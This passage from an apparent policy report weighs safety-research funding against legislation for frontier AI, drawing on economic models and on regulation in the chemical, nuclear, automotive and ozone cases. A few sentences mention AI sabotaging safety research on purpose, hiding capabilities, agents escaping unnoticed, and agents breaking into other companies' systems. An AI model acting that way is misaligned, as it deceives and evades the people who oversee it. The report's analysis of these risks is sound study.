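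Other changes would reverse the finding that companies should cut service to customers rather than slow AI development. Slowing down becomes the better choice once customers have lost about 30% of their service, or if a company uses more than 64% of its computing power for capability research. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing implies that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026. The rest, at least 73%, went to research, model development, internal use and free users. On those figures, Anthropic should slow its capability research rather than ration service to customers, unless free users and internal use take up enough to bring the research share below 64%. Companies should also take computing power from capability research first if each further cut in service would soon hurt customers badly.

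Capability spillover causes a different problem. A regulator who has to choose the split between time and research before knowing whether to expect spillover can end up with a risk almost six percentage points higher than one who knows.

In every version, a regulator imposes the division of computing power and can see how the company uses its chips, and the company has no aims of its own. In practice, officials can tell whether a chip is training a model or serving customers, but would find it much harder to tell safety research from capability research, so a company could relabel one as the other. Companies also don't come close to Gan's plan by choice. In one week of 2026, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research computing. So most of the reduction in risk comes from research, but achieving it takes something like legislation.

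### What competition does to time and money

Gan's main scenario has only one company. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models several companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking. Each company divides its resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more companies, more goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster when it arrives. Above a certain market size, companies keep racing even though they would expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

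In this model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can make the outcome safer or more dangerous, depending on whether the market is above or below the critical size. A donor or government that gives companies computing power without conditions therefore can't count on reducing the risk. Limits on resources, binding commitments by companies and a cautious public competitor can all help in some circumstances.

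The model's weakest assumption is that the industry's resources are fixed. In reality, a new competitor usually brings its own investors, and donors pay for safety research that no company would fund. The model also assumes that companies choose between speed and safety only once, so they can't slow down when they see a warning.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up or slow down their AI development at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and once the companies' AI gets ahead of it, a disaster can end the profits of both. Faster safety research can make a slowdown less costly without causing the companies to slow down. Even if safety research advances almost as fast as AI possibly can, both companies racing at full speed remains a stable outcome, because neither gains by slowing down alone.

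They also find a more hopeful outcome, in which two evenly matched companies both pause while their AI is only a little ahead of safety research. Once it is too far ahead, they race, which is a reason to try to agree on pacing early. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a companion to Gan's paper, Fudenberg and Koh also show that hidden capabilities make these pauses harder to sustain. This is a good reason to have embedded evaluators.

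Competition sometimes delays a product's release. *AI Safety and Competition*, by Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, shows that a company may hold a product back so that a rival discovers the dangers first. This seems more likely for an unproven product than for a frontier model, where a delay of a few months can lose customers.

### How much it would be worth spending

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from how much people would pay to avoid the danger. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000, which is more than a year of the country's output per person. Jones combines this value with a range of guesses about the size of the risk and how much spending can reduce it. Across 10 million simulations, the best amount to spend averages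 8.1% of national output a year, and it is at least 1% in about two-thirds of them. The calculation includes only people alive today.

For the United States, 1% of output is more than $300 billion a year, or over 150 times what the donors on Manifund's list expect to give. In the model, the best amount to spend each year is lower when there is more time. In a typical case, it is about 10% of output if the danger is 20 years away, but nearly 17% if the danger is five years away, because people have fewer years in which to spend.

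In his central case, Jones assumes that spending an entire year's output would remove half of the risk that money can remove. No measurement supports that figure, and the best amount to spend is very sensitive to it. That amount would fall to zero if spending were five times less effective, and it is zero in a third of the simulations.

The result also doesn't favour research over law. It was inspired by the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of output by limiting their own activity. Output lost to slower AI development could be a similar cost. Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the revenue on safety research, which would require both legislation and researchers.

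### When AI does the safety research

If AI can do the work of safety researchers, more funding might produce in months the research that used to take years. OpenAI was counting on this in 2023, when it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a four-year effort to align superintelligence, which was to start by building an automated alignment researcher. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible in 2024.

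The idea looks more realistic now. In the LessWrong model, increasing researchers' labour tenfold, as Cotra thinks AI has done at Anthropic, would multiply progress by about 3.2, slightly more than the gain from doubling the time.

But the same AI also speeds up capability research. If it makes both kinds of research twice as fast, safety researchers will know as much when a dangerous capability arrives as they would have known without AI's help, but everyone else will have had half as long to prepare. AI doesn't make Congress vote sooner, and it can't shorten a study that has to follow real users for a year. AI weakens the case for delay only if it speeds up safety research more than capability research.

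AI may speed up safety research by less than METR's estimate, which applies to well-specified tasks. An AI can try thousands of ways to raise a model's benchmark score because it can check each result against the score, but no score measures whether a model shares its developers' aims. People would have to judge much of the work themselves, and they might approve research that is convincing but wrong. Training on human feedback has long had the same weakness. An AI with aims of its own might also do the research badly on purpose. AI may help first with preventing misuse, where these problems are smaller because testers can measure how long a filter withstands attempts to get past it.

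Automated research can strengthen the case for delay if the delay comes at the right time. Suppose a company stopped training more capable models for a year and used its existing ones for safety research. If this increased its research labour tenfold, the company would do ten years' worth of thinking in that year, but it would make less than ten years' progress because experiments would still need computing power. The same pause in 2023 would have produced little more than one year's worth of thinking, because AI could do little of the research then. The pause would have to begin after AI became useful for safety research and before it became dangerous, and nobody knows how long that period will last or whether it has begun.

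Donors cannot easily buy this kind of labour. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that companies keep stronger models for their own use and run them with far more computing power than outsiders have. A safety researcher at a nonprofit therefore works with weaker tools than a capability researcher at Anthropic or OpenAI. Donations can pay for more computing power, but outsiders will get the strongest models only if the companies share them or a law requires them to.

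## What other industries show about binding rules and self-regulation

Frontier AI laws and AI companies' promises are too new for anyone to have measured how much harm they prevent. But factories, cars, medicines, chemical plants and nuclear reactors have operated under binding rules or voluntary schemes for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results. The hard part is working out what would have happened without those rules or schemes. American chemical pollution, for example, was falling for many reasons at once, and companies that join a voluntary scheme differ from those that stay out. The value of each study therefore depends mainly on which groups it compares.

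### Workplace inspections

Safety inspectors often visit a workplace because of an accident or a complaint, so inspected firms tend to have more injuries than others. Simply comparing inspected firms with uninspected ones could make inspections look useless or even harmful. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that even studies that adjust for such differences can be highly inaccurate. But California's safety agency also inspects some firms in dangerous industries at random.

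In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 firms randomly chosen for inspection with 409 similar firms that were eligible but not chosen. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%, relative to the comparison firms. The true reductions could be from about 2% to 18% for injuries and from 8% to 51% for costs. They found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales, or made firms more likely to close.

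The study is slightly weaker than its title suggests. According to the US Department of Labor's review, published under the same title, the researchers knew which firms the agency had inspected at random but not the full list it had drawn from, so they built a comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and a few other features. Inspectors also had some discretion to skip selected firms. The department therefore rates the evidence that inspections caused the improvement as moderate. In the study's favour, injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections.

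Since all 818 firms were under the same safety laws, the study measures what an inspection adds to a law already in force. The law's total effect could be larger, because firms may take care in case an inspector comes. The result supports laws that require inspections, as the SAFE AI Act would. It is less relevant to laws that mainly require companies to publish documents.

### Safer cars and riskier drivers

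In the late 1960s the United States government began to require safety features in new cars. Kahane (2015), in *Lives saved by vehicle safety technologies*, estimated for the national road safety agency how many lives these and later features had saved. According to Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA*, the total for 1960 to 2012 was 613,501, and seat belts accounted for more than half.

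Kahane's model starts from recorded deaths and adds the deaths that would have occurred without each feature, using the agency's earlier estimates of how well the features work. For instance, if a belt halves the chance of dying in a crash, 100 deaths among people wearing belts imply that 200 would have died without belts, so belts saved 100 lives.

The model therefore compares cars with and without the technology, rather than a country with and without the law. Carmakers introduced some features before the government required them, and would probably have added more without a requirement because customers want to survive a crash. Seat belts save only the people who wear them, and many people started wearing them because of separate state laws. Federal standards probably saved a good deal fewer than the full 613,501 lives.

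The economist Sam Peltzman doubted that the first car safety standards had reduced road deaths. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists those standards as seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens, dual brakes and padded instrument panels. In 1975 he compared road deaths after the standards with what he would have expected from earlier trends and economic conditions. His most confident conclusion, quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate". He thought drivers who felt safer took more risks, so fewer people died inside cars but more died outside them. In a companion study, *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975), he described the evidence as broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking.

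Safety standards could plausibly lead people to crash more often, but the increase would have to be large to cancel the benefit. Suppose that 100 people in cars and 20 pedestrians die each year, and that new standards halve the chance that a crash kills someone in the car. If people drive as before, total deaths fall from 120 to 70. If they have 20% more crashes, deaths fall to 84. Deaths return to 120 only if they have about 71% more crashes.

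Leon Robertson, a road safety researcher, replied to Peltzman in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977), citing other studies in which seat belts and designs that met the federal standards had substantially reduced deaths among people in crashes. In *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981), he used records of 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes from 1975 to 1978. After adjusting for vehicle type and age, he estimated that the standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths. Regulated cars were also involved in somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, whereas Peltzman's theory predicts more.

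Graham and Garber (1984), in *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation*, noted that many researchers still thought the standards had failed to save lives. Robertson's evidence is imperfect, since people who drove newer cars may already have been more careful. But the result for pedestrians is hard to explain if riskier driving offset the whole benefit of the standards, so they very probably saved lives, even if riskier driving offset part of the benefit.

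AI developers could react as Peltzman thought drivers did. A company that must install a filter against weapons requests might release a more capable model than it would have released without the filter. A law that requires a safeguard but does not limit the remaining risk is the most vulnerable to this response.

### When caution costs lives

Peltzman's earlier work on medicines is a more serious challenge to regulation. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States, Congress required companies to prove to the Food and Drug Administration that a new drug worked before selling it. This delayed new drugs, and some patients died waiting for ones that could have helped them. Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences* recounts Peltzman's 1973 argument that the harm from these delays exceeded any benefit by orders of magnitude.

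Drug regulators have a reason to be too slow. If they approve a dangerous drug, newspapers can identify the victims, but nobody can say which patients would have lived had a good drug been approved sooner. An AI licensing agency would be under the same pressure, especially if a model it held back would have been useful in medicine or in finding security flaws.

The size of the loss is harder to establish than its existence. Companies had already begun to introduce fewer new drugs before 1962, so the law can't explain the whole decline. Some of the drugs that never appeared would not have worked, and doctors also learned from the required trials which treatments to use. Peltzman's result is better evidence that drug approval can be too slow than that a country should do without it.

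With nuclear power, safety rules may have held back the safer technology. American utilities cancelled many reactors in the 1970s and 1980s as construction costs rose. Supporters of nuclear power blame regulators, who changed their requirements during construction and forced companies to redesign and rebuild plants. Utilities burned more coal instead, and air pollution from coal kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, even counting nuclear accidents. If the rules led to this switch, they may have caused more deaths than they prevented.

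Others blame the utilities' poor management, high interest rates and slower growth in demand for electricity. These causes are difficult to separate because they changed together. Cooper, in *Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Economics*, assembled data on 251 planned American reactors and about two dozen factors that might have affected whether utilities finished them and at what cost. These factors include the rules in force, the fines imposed, the reactor's size, its builder, the industry's experience and the state of the economy. The dispute is therefore about how much of the cost the rules explain and whether the public would have accepted more reactors without them.

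In both cases, the harm from delay depends on what people use while they wait. A patient without a new drug may die of the disease, and a city without a reactor may burn coal. If a regulator delays a frontier model, most customers will keep using last year's model, whose faults people know better. The delay would do more harm if customers switched to a downloadable model with fewer safeguards. A licensing law that covered only some developers would make that switch more likely.

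### Responsible Care

In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies found that the public blamed all of them. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another.

The industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of principles and more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe how little the scheme required. Companies had to keep reducing waste, but the scheme did not specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress and sent in a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but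 no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never expelled one for falling short, partly because competition law restricts how far rivals can punish one another.

King and Lenox used the government's register of toxic emissions to track 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same industry. The companies that joined Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, tended to be larger, better known and more polluting than the rest. After joining, they improved more slowly than companies outside the program.

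That last result became statistically insignificant when the researchers allowed for permanent differences between companies. But this method relies on companies joining or leaving, and few did after 1990. King and Lenox are more confident that the scheme did not speed up its members' progress than that it slowed it. Meanwhile, the industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half. One possible explanation is that Responsible Care drew campaigners' attention to companies that had not joined.

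A dirty company may join a self-regulation scheme because it needs the good publicity, which would make the scheme look less effective than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. An earlier draft illustrates the method with Dow Chemical. If local pressure over a plant in New Jersey leads Dow to join, its plant in Louisiana also becomes a member, for reasons unrelated to pollution in Louisiana. Such plants show the effect of joining more clearly, provided that Dow doesn't apply in Louisiana what it learned in New Jersey.

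The study found that members' plants polluted 15.9% more than equivalent plants outside the scheme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so membership cancelled roughly four years of progress. The exact figure is uncertain because an earlier draft, which used fewer plants and measured pollution per employee, mostly found no effect, though a few of its analyses found an increase of 7–9%. Neither the draft nor the final paper found that the average member became cleaner.

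The same two economists got a very different result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. When they matched members with similar non-members, the effect was less than a quarter as large, but it was still worth an estimated $180 million a year.

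The most likely reason for the difference is whom each problem harms. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant, injures its workers and stops production, while most of the harm from toxic emissions falls on the neighbours. Responsible Care seems to have helped companies do what was already in their interest, perhaps by spreading good methods, and failed where the harm fell on others. This closely matches the externality argument for AI legislation, and suggests that self-governance will do more to prevent faults that embarrass an AI company and lose it customers than to prevent harm to people who never use its products.

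### Outside auditors

From 2005 the association required every member to hire an accredited outside auditor and complete a first audit by the end of 2007. The old system had been weak. In 1992 a campaign group telephoned 192 member plants and asked nine questions about safety policies that the scheme required them to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that about one in ten plants answered all nine.

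But the audits had no measurable effect on accidents or emissions. Li and colleagues compared members with similar non-members before and after 2005, across 1,460 plants, and found no significant effect on accidents. The published version, *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found the same across 1,136 plants. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010.

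Vidovic and colleagues suggest two reasons in an early draft. First, the auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing its environmental goals, but the scheme set no limit on how much a company could pollute. Second, government rules covered 13% of the scheme's activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002, so companies outside the scheme had to do most of the same things. The lack of an effect on accidents may instead be because plants already had good reasons of their own to prevent them, as Li and colleagues suggest.

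Outside audits sometimes work. In two careful studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, certified plants reduced their pollution more than others did. But companies usually choose to seek that certificate, whereas Responsible Care imposed its audits on every member, including the reluctant ones. Six AI companies promised the White House they would hire auditors, who may have the same trouble as Responsible Care's because the companies will write the standards themselves.

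### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident killed nobody directly, but it frightened the country. A panel appointed by President Carter recommended that the industry set up a body to police itself, and the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

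INPO inspects each plant with a team of about 20 people, including staff from other utilities. It then grades every plant in front of the assembled chief executives, as *The spill report* in Oil & Gas Journal describes. By about 2011 it was inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites every two years (*Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*, in the same journal). A chief executive whose plant gets a bad grade has to explain it to peers who know how a reactor should run and who will suffer if that plant fails. The utilities' mutual insurer also takes the grades into account.

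The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how INPO and the government worked together. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the plant's owner, the Philadelphia Electric Company, to shut it down. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) lists reasons including inattentive operators in the control room and managers who had failed to identify or correct the problem. The company proposed a plan for reopening, and the NRC says that in January 1988 INPO issued a highly critical report calling the plan insufficient. The company's president resigned within weeks, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert.

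The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. The accompanying fine, the largest in the NRC's history, was $1.25 million, or one two-hundredth as much. The power to keep a reactor closed was therefore a much greater threat than the power to fine its owner, which is a reason to doubt that fines of $1 million, like those in California's SB 53, will deter a frontier AI company. Peach Bottom also shows a limit of self-regulation, because INPO had existed for more than seven years when the government had to step in.

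The main scholarly case for INPO is Joseph Rees's 1994 book, *Hostages of Each Other*. From well over 100 interviews, Rees describes appalling safety practices before Three Mile Island and a transformation afterwards, and gives INPO much of the credit. Interviews can show how the pressure worked, but not how safe the plants would have been without INPO. Every utility with a reactor joined, so there is no group of non-members to compare. The NRC also tightened its own rules after the accident, and operators gained experience. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite this problem in their draft as a reason to study the chemical industry instead.

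The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, concluded after a two-year investigation that the NRC had let significant safety problems go unfixed for years (*Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*). If so, INPO may deserve more of the credit for any improvement, or the improvement may be smaller than Rees thought. The evidence that INPO succeeded is therefore of a weaker kind than the evidence that Responsible Care failed on pollution, although most scholars who compare the two accept both conclusions.

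### Why INPO did better

The table sets INPO beside Responsible Care as it was before the outside audits.

| | Early Responsible Care | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 130 to 160 companies | 26 utilities (about 2011) |
| Who inspected | Each company assessed itself | Visiting teams that included other utilities' staff |
| Result of a bad assessment | Quiet pressure and offers of help | A low grade in front of other chief executives, and possibly a report to the regulator |
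| Effect of one member's disaster on the others | A worse reputation and perhaps stricter laws | Possible closure of reactors across the country |
| Competition between members | Strong | Weak, because regulation limited it |
| Regulator behind the scheme | Pollution agencies with no formal role in it | The NRC, which could shut a plant |

King and Lenox, following Rees, put most weight on the regulator, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. A utility that ignored INPO's private advice knew that INPO could go to the NRC, which could shut its plant down. The two arrangements helped each other because INPO's inspectors knew more about running reactors than most officials did, and the NRC had the legal power that INPO lacked.

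Weak competition among utilities also mattered. They sold electricity in separate territories at prices set by the states, so a utility could tell another how to prevent an accident without losing customers. Chemical companies were rivals, and many of their methods were trade secrets.

Shared exposure to disaster can't by itself make self-regulation work, because the chemical industry had it too after Bhopal. King and Lenox explain that the chemical companies shared a reputation, which an association can protect by changing what people think as well as by reducing pollution. Reactor owners were less able to rely on changing opinion, because one more meltdown could have turned the whole country against them regardless of their advertising.

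Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few companies, and a disaster at one could bring strict rules or a shutdown for all of them. But AI companies compete much harder than utilities did, and no American regulator has clear authority to close a dangerous AI project. An AI version of INPO would therefore work much better alongside a law than in place of one. William Reilly, who co-chaired the presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, similarly said that any INPO for oil companies would come on top of strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal.

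### When companies keep voluntary commitments

Two schemes are too few to support a general rule. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) drew a larger sample from American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. They examined which of the plants that had committed to policing their own compliance actually improved.

Plants were more likely to follow through on commitments to regulate themselves when regulators heavily inspected them and their competitors, and less likely when they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were also significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

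Short and Toffel's finding about threats can be reconciled with King and Lenox's conclusion that self-regulation needs sanctions if the timing of the sanction matters. A company that makes a promise only to escape a penalty has achieved its aim once it has made the promise, whereas one that promises freely and then expects an inspection has a reason to follow through. For AI, this favours routine inspection of every developer over a government dropping a threatened penalty in return for a pledge. However, Short and Toffel did not assign threats at random, and officials may have threatened the plants that were least likely to improve anyway.

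The result for plants with poor records matters most for catastrophic risk. Self-regulation worked best for the plants that needed it least. That may be acceptable for air pollution, where the total matters and good plants can partly make up for bad ones, but it is much less acceptable for advanced AI, where one careless developer could cause a disaster.

Andrew King's later paper for the Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, lists what effective schemes have in common. They face outside pressure, such as from campaigners or the threat of regulation. They also have clear and impartial checks, often by third parties, and a forum in which members can revise the rules. Researchers who measured Responsible Care's later results still found no improvement, even though the scheme had acquired outside auditors by then, so impartial checks are evidently not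 enough if the standard is weak.

### How far the comparison reaches

The California study could detect a 9% fall in workplace injuries because such injuries are common. King and Lenox left accidents out of their measure of performance because accidents are too rare to provide much information about a company. A catastrophe caused by AI would be far rarer than a chemical accident. Suppose the chance of one is 1% a year and a law halves it. The probability of a century without a catastrophe would be 37% without the law and 61% with it, so even a hundred years without one would be weak evidence that the law had worked.

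In each of these industries, people also acted after visible harm. Thousands had died on the roads every year before the government set standards for cars, and drug laws, Responsible Care and INPO each followed a particular disaster or near-disaster. The industries and the people who had to learn from the mistakes survived, but an early accident with a very capable AI might leave less opportunity to learn. Three Mile Island is the most encouraging precedent, since the utilities changed their behaviour after an accident that killed nobody directly. Incidents in which AI agents break into other companies' systems could prompt a similar change.

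Older technologies also changed slowly enough for rules to keep up. The seat belt that regulators required in the 1960s still works in a new car, and a nuclear reactor changes little in the two years between INPO inspections. At its 2025 rate, OpenAI would release about a dozen major models in that time. An inspector who came every two years would miss most of them, which is a good argument for evaluators who stay inside the company.

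The evidence is more useful for misuse than for loss of control. Attempts to use AI for cyberattacks are frequent, so regulators could compare inspected and uninspected developers much as Levine and colleagues compared firms. For loss of control, they would have to count smaller incidents and hope that these rise and fall with the risk of a large one. The two may not move together, since Responsible Care apparently reduced accidents but increased pollution over the same years. Reported escapes by AI agents could also fall either because the agents had become safer or because they had become better at escaping unnoticed.

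## What other technologies show about the order of research and law

In at least two cases, governments required safety methods that nobody had invented yet, and companies then produced them. These cases contradict a common argument from people who want to fund research before legislating, that a law can't require a method that doesn't exist. Earlier research still deserves some of the credit, because in both cases scientists had already identified the harm and engineers had a rough idea of the remedy.

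### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays, foams and solvents. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, predicted that CFCs would destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. The US Atomic Energy Commission had supported their research. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that DuPont, the largest producer, and other chemical companies then gave academic scientists $3–5 million to test the theory, and that DuPont lobbied for a delay of two or three years while the scientists worked.

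The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, which was easy because pump sprays were cheap. Refrigerators and air conditioners needed new chemicals. Edward Parson, who wrote the standard history of the ozone negotiations, described the search for them in Grist (2011). In 1979 DuPont reported that several substitutes were possible but would cost at least twice as much as CFCs and take ten years to develop. The threat of wider regulation then faded, and within a year DuPont and its competitors had stopped their research. When the threat returned in 1986, DuPont gave the same report because it had done no more work.

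Other sources support this sequence. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, cites Parson's book as evidence that the research ended around 1981. In September 1986 DuPont wrote that "neither the market-place nor regulatory policy" had given companies enough reason to commercialise the substitutes, and that doing so would take about five years with the right incentives. The fading threat of regulation was only one reason for the pause. Maxwell and Briscoe point out that new scientific reports in the early 1980s had also cut the predicted loss of ozone from 10–15% to 2–4%.

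Publicly funded British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998 and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Governments signed before scientists had resolved the main disputes about the hole, which happened the following year, according to Parson (2003) in *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons*. They also acted before substitutes were ready, since Parson says that the crucial technical advances "all came after, not before" the decision to cut. When DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, it still only hoped to have alternatives for refrigeration within five years, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*.

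Dugoua tested whether the treaty caused the research by counting patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 possible substitutes and comparing them with counts for industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. The treaty appears to have increased patents by about 400% and articles by about 500%. A second way of making the comparison gave increases of 135% and 180%. Patents rose gradually, which is evidence against a popular story that DuPont had secretly perfected its substitutes before supporting the treaty. Dugoua knows of no public grants for this work, so the companies apparently paid for most of it themselves. Some of the increase may be due to stronger evidence of harm that emerged in 1988, which also made stricter rules more likely.

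DuPont stood to gain from regulation. CFCs had become barely profitable, and Maxwell and Briscoe report that the company expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much if governments forced customers to switch. Pielke, in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, adds that DuPont had identified the leading substitute in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. He quotes the political scientist Karen Litfin, who wrote that substitutes required regulation, but that many people thought regulation was impossible "without the promise of substitutes". Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, similarly argues that companies limited what governments could do because they controlled the technology.

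These accounts are compatible with Parson's. Academic research in the 1970s gave governments their only reason to regulate, and regulation then brought substitutes from the laboratory to market. Without the threat of law, the substitutes would probably have stayed in the laboratory, as they did from 1981 to 1986.

The treaty also changed what companies were willing to tell governments. In 1979, one expert study concluded that the United States could cut its CFC use by at most 25% at any price, and another put the limit at 50%. According to *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, in Issues in Science and Technology, such studies usually fail because no company wants to lend its best engineers to people who may regulate it. Once the cuts were law, companies that used CFCs needed help to comply, so they sent their experts to the treaty's technical panel. The panel kept finding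 that faster cuts were possible, and use of ozone-depleting chemicals fell by 95% in 15 years. A legislature that asks AI companies whether a safety standard is feasible before requiring it may therefore get an overly pessimistic answer.

### Car exhaust

A catalytic converter is a device in a car's exhaust system that turns pollutants into less harmful gases. The idea came before the law that required converters. According to Dexter (1979), in *Case Study of the Innovation Process*, a scientist at the California Institute of Technology linked exhaust to smog in 1951, and the carmakers' own researchers named converters as the most promising remedy in 1957.

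In 1963 California passed a law requiring exhaust controls within a year of the state certifying that practical devices existed. In March 1964 the carmakers said they could not fit any before the 1967 models. In June the state certified four devices, three of them converters from independent firms. By August the carmakers were saying they could fit their own devices to the 1966 models. They met the standard by adjusting engines and adding air pumps, and did not use the converters.

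The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required much more. New cars had to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by 1975, and 90% less nitrogen oxides by 1976. Congress set the limits but let the companies choose the technology. Johnson (2016) writes in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry* that no technology at the time met the limits, and that the companies would probably not have tackled pollution without regulation. Some engineers agreed at the time. According to Johnson's *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile*, the president of their professional society wrote in 1970 that buyers would not choose to pay more for cleaner cars, so government had to shape the market.

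The law worked, but late. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could suspend the limits for a year if companies could not meet them. It held hearings to find out whether they could, but this was hard to establish because a 1969 legal settlement had barred carmakers from sharing their emissions research, as Vinsel explains in *Establishing the State of the Art*. One catalyst maker testified that its converter had lasted 25,000 miles. Ford replied that the test had used lead-free petrol, which drivers would not be able to buy. Research on converters could not have changed what petrol stations sold, but *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* reports that the EPA then introduced rules requiring unleaded petrol for cars with converters.

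Most new cars had converters from the 1975 models onwards, but these met only temporary, weaker limits. In 1977 Congress postponed the full cut in hydrocarbons to 1980 and the other two limits to 1981, and it relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1 gram per mile. By then Volvo had already built a car that met the original limits, with a converter that treated all three pollutants. A General Motors vice president had called that design "a theoretical possibility" in early 1975. Dexter thinks that without foreign competitors the design might never have been proved practical, and that Congress might then have weakened the limits further. Cars are now 99% cleaner than in 1970, according to Resilience's *How California's war on smog* (2026).

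*Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007) tests whether the law caused the inventions, using 2,098 American patents on emission controls from 1970 to 1998. Patenting rose quickly in the early 1970s and fell from the middle of the decade as deadlines slipped. The count stayed below 50 a year until the late 1980s, then grew again as California and Congress tightened the rules. Carmakers and their suppliers both followed this pattern, which the general trend in car patents did not explain. The timing is good evidence that companies invent what they expect to need. But the study has no unregulated group for comparison, and it measures the strictness of the law by what pollution devices cost, which depends partly on what companies had already invented.

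The same carmakers responded very differently to a rule on crash protection. In 1970 the government ordered them to protect front-seat passengers automatically, in practice with airbags, by July 1973. The rule stalled, and airbags became compulsory in all new cars only in the late 1990s. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, describe an explanation by David Gerard and Lester Lave. The safety agency could postpone its own deadline, while the EPA had to rely on Congress for long delays, so carmakers took the EPA more seriously. Lee and colleagues suspect that technical difficulty mattered too. If Gerard and Lave are right, AI rules that an agency can easily revise have a drawback, because companies may spend their effort on getting the rules revised.

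The most direct comparison of law with research money comes from power stations. *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) studied equipment that removes sulphur dioxide from smoke. It found that regulation, even when companies only expected it, did more to induce invention than public spending on research. However, engineers already knew how to remove sulphur, so the result is weak evidence about research on a problem that nobody knows how to solve.

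Laws that demand an invention can also fail. In 1990 California ordered large carmakers to make 2% of the cars they sold there in 1998 emission-free, rising to 10% by 2003. Batteries were not good enough, and in 1996 the state dropped the early targets. Historians write less about such failures than about the catalytic converter, so forcing an invention can look easier than it is.

### Recombinant DNA

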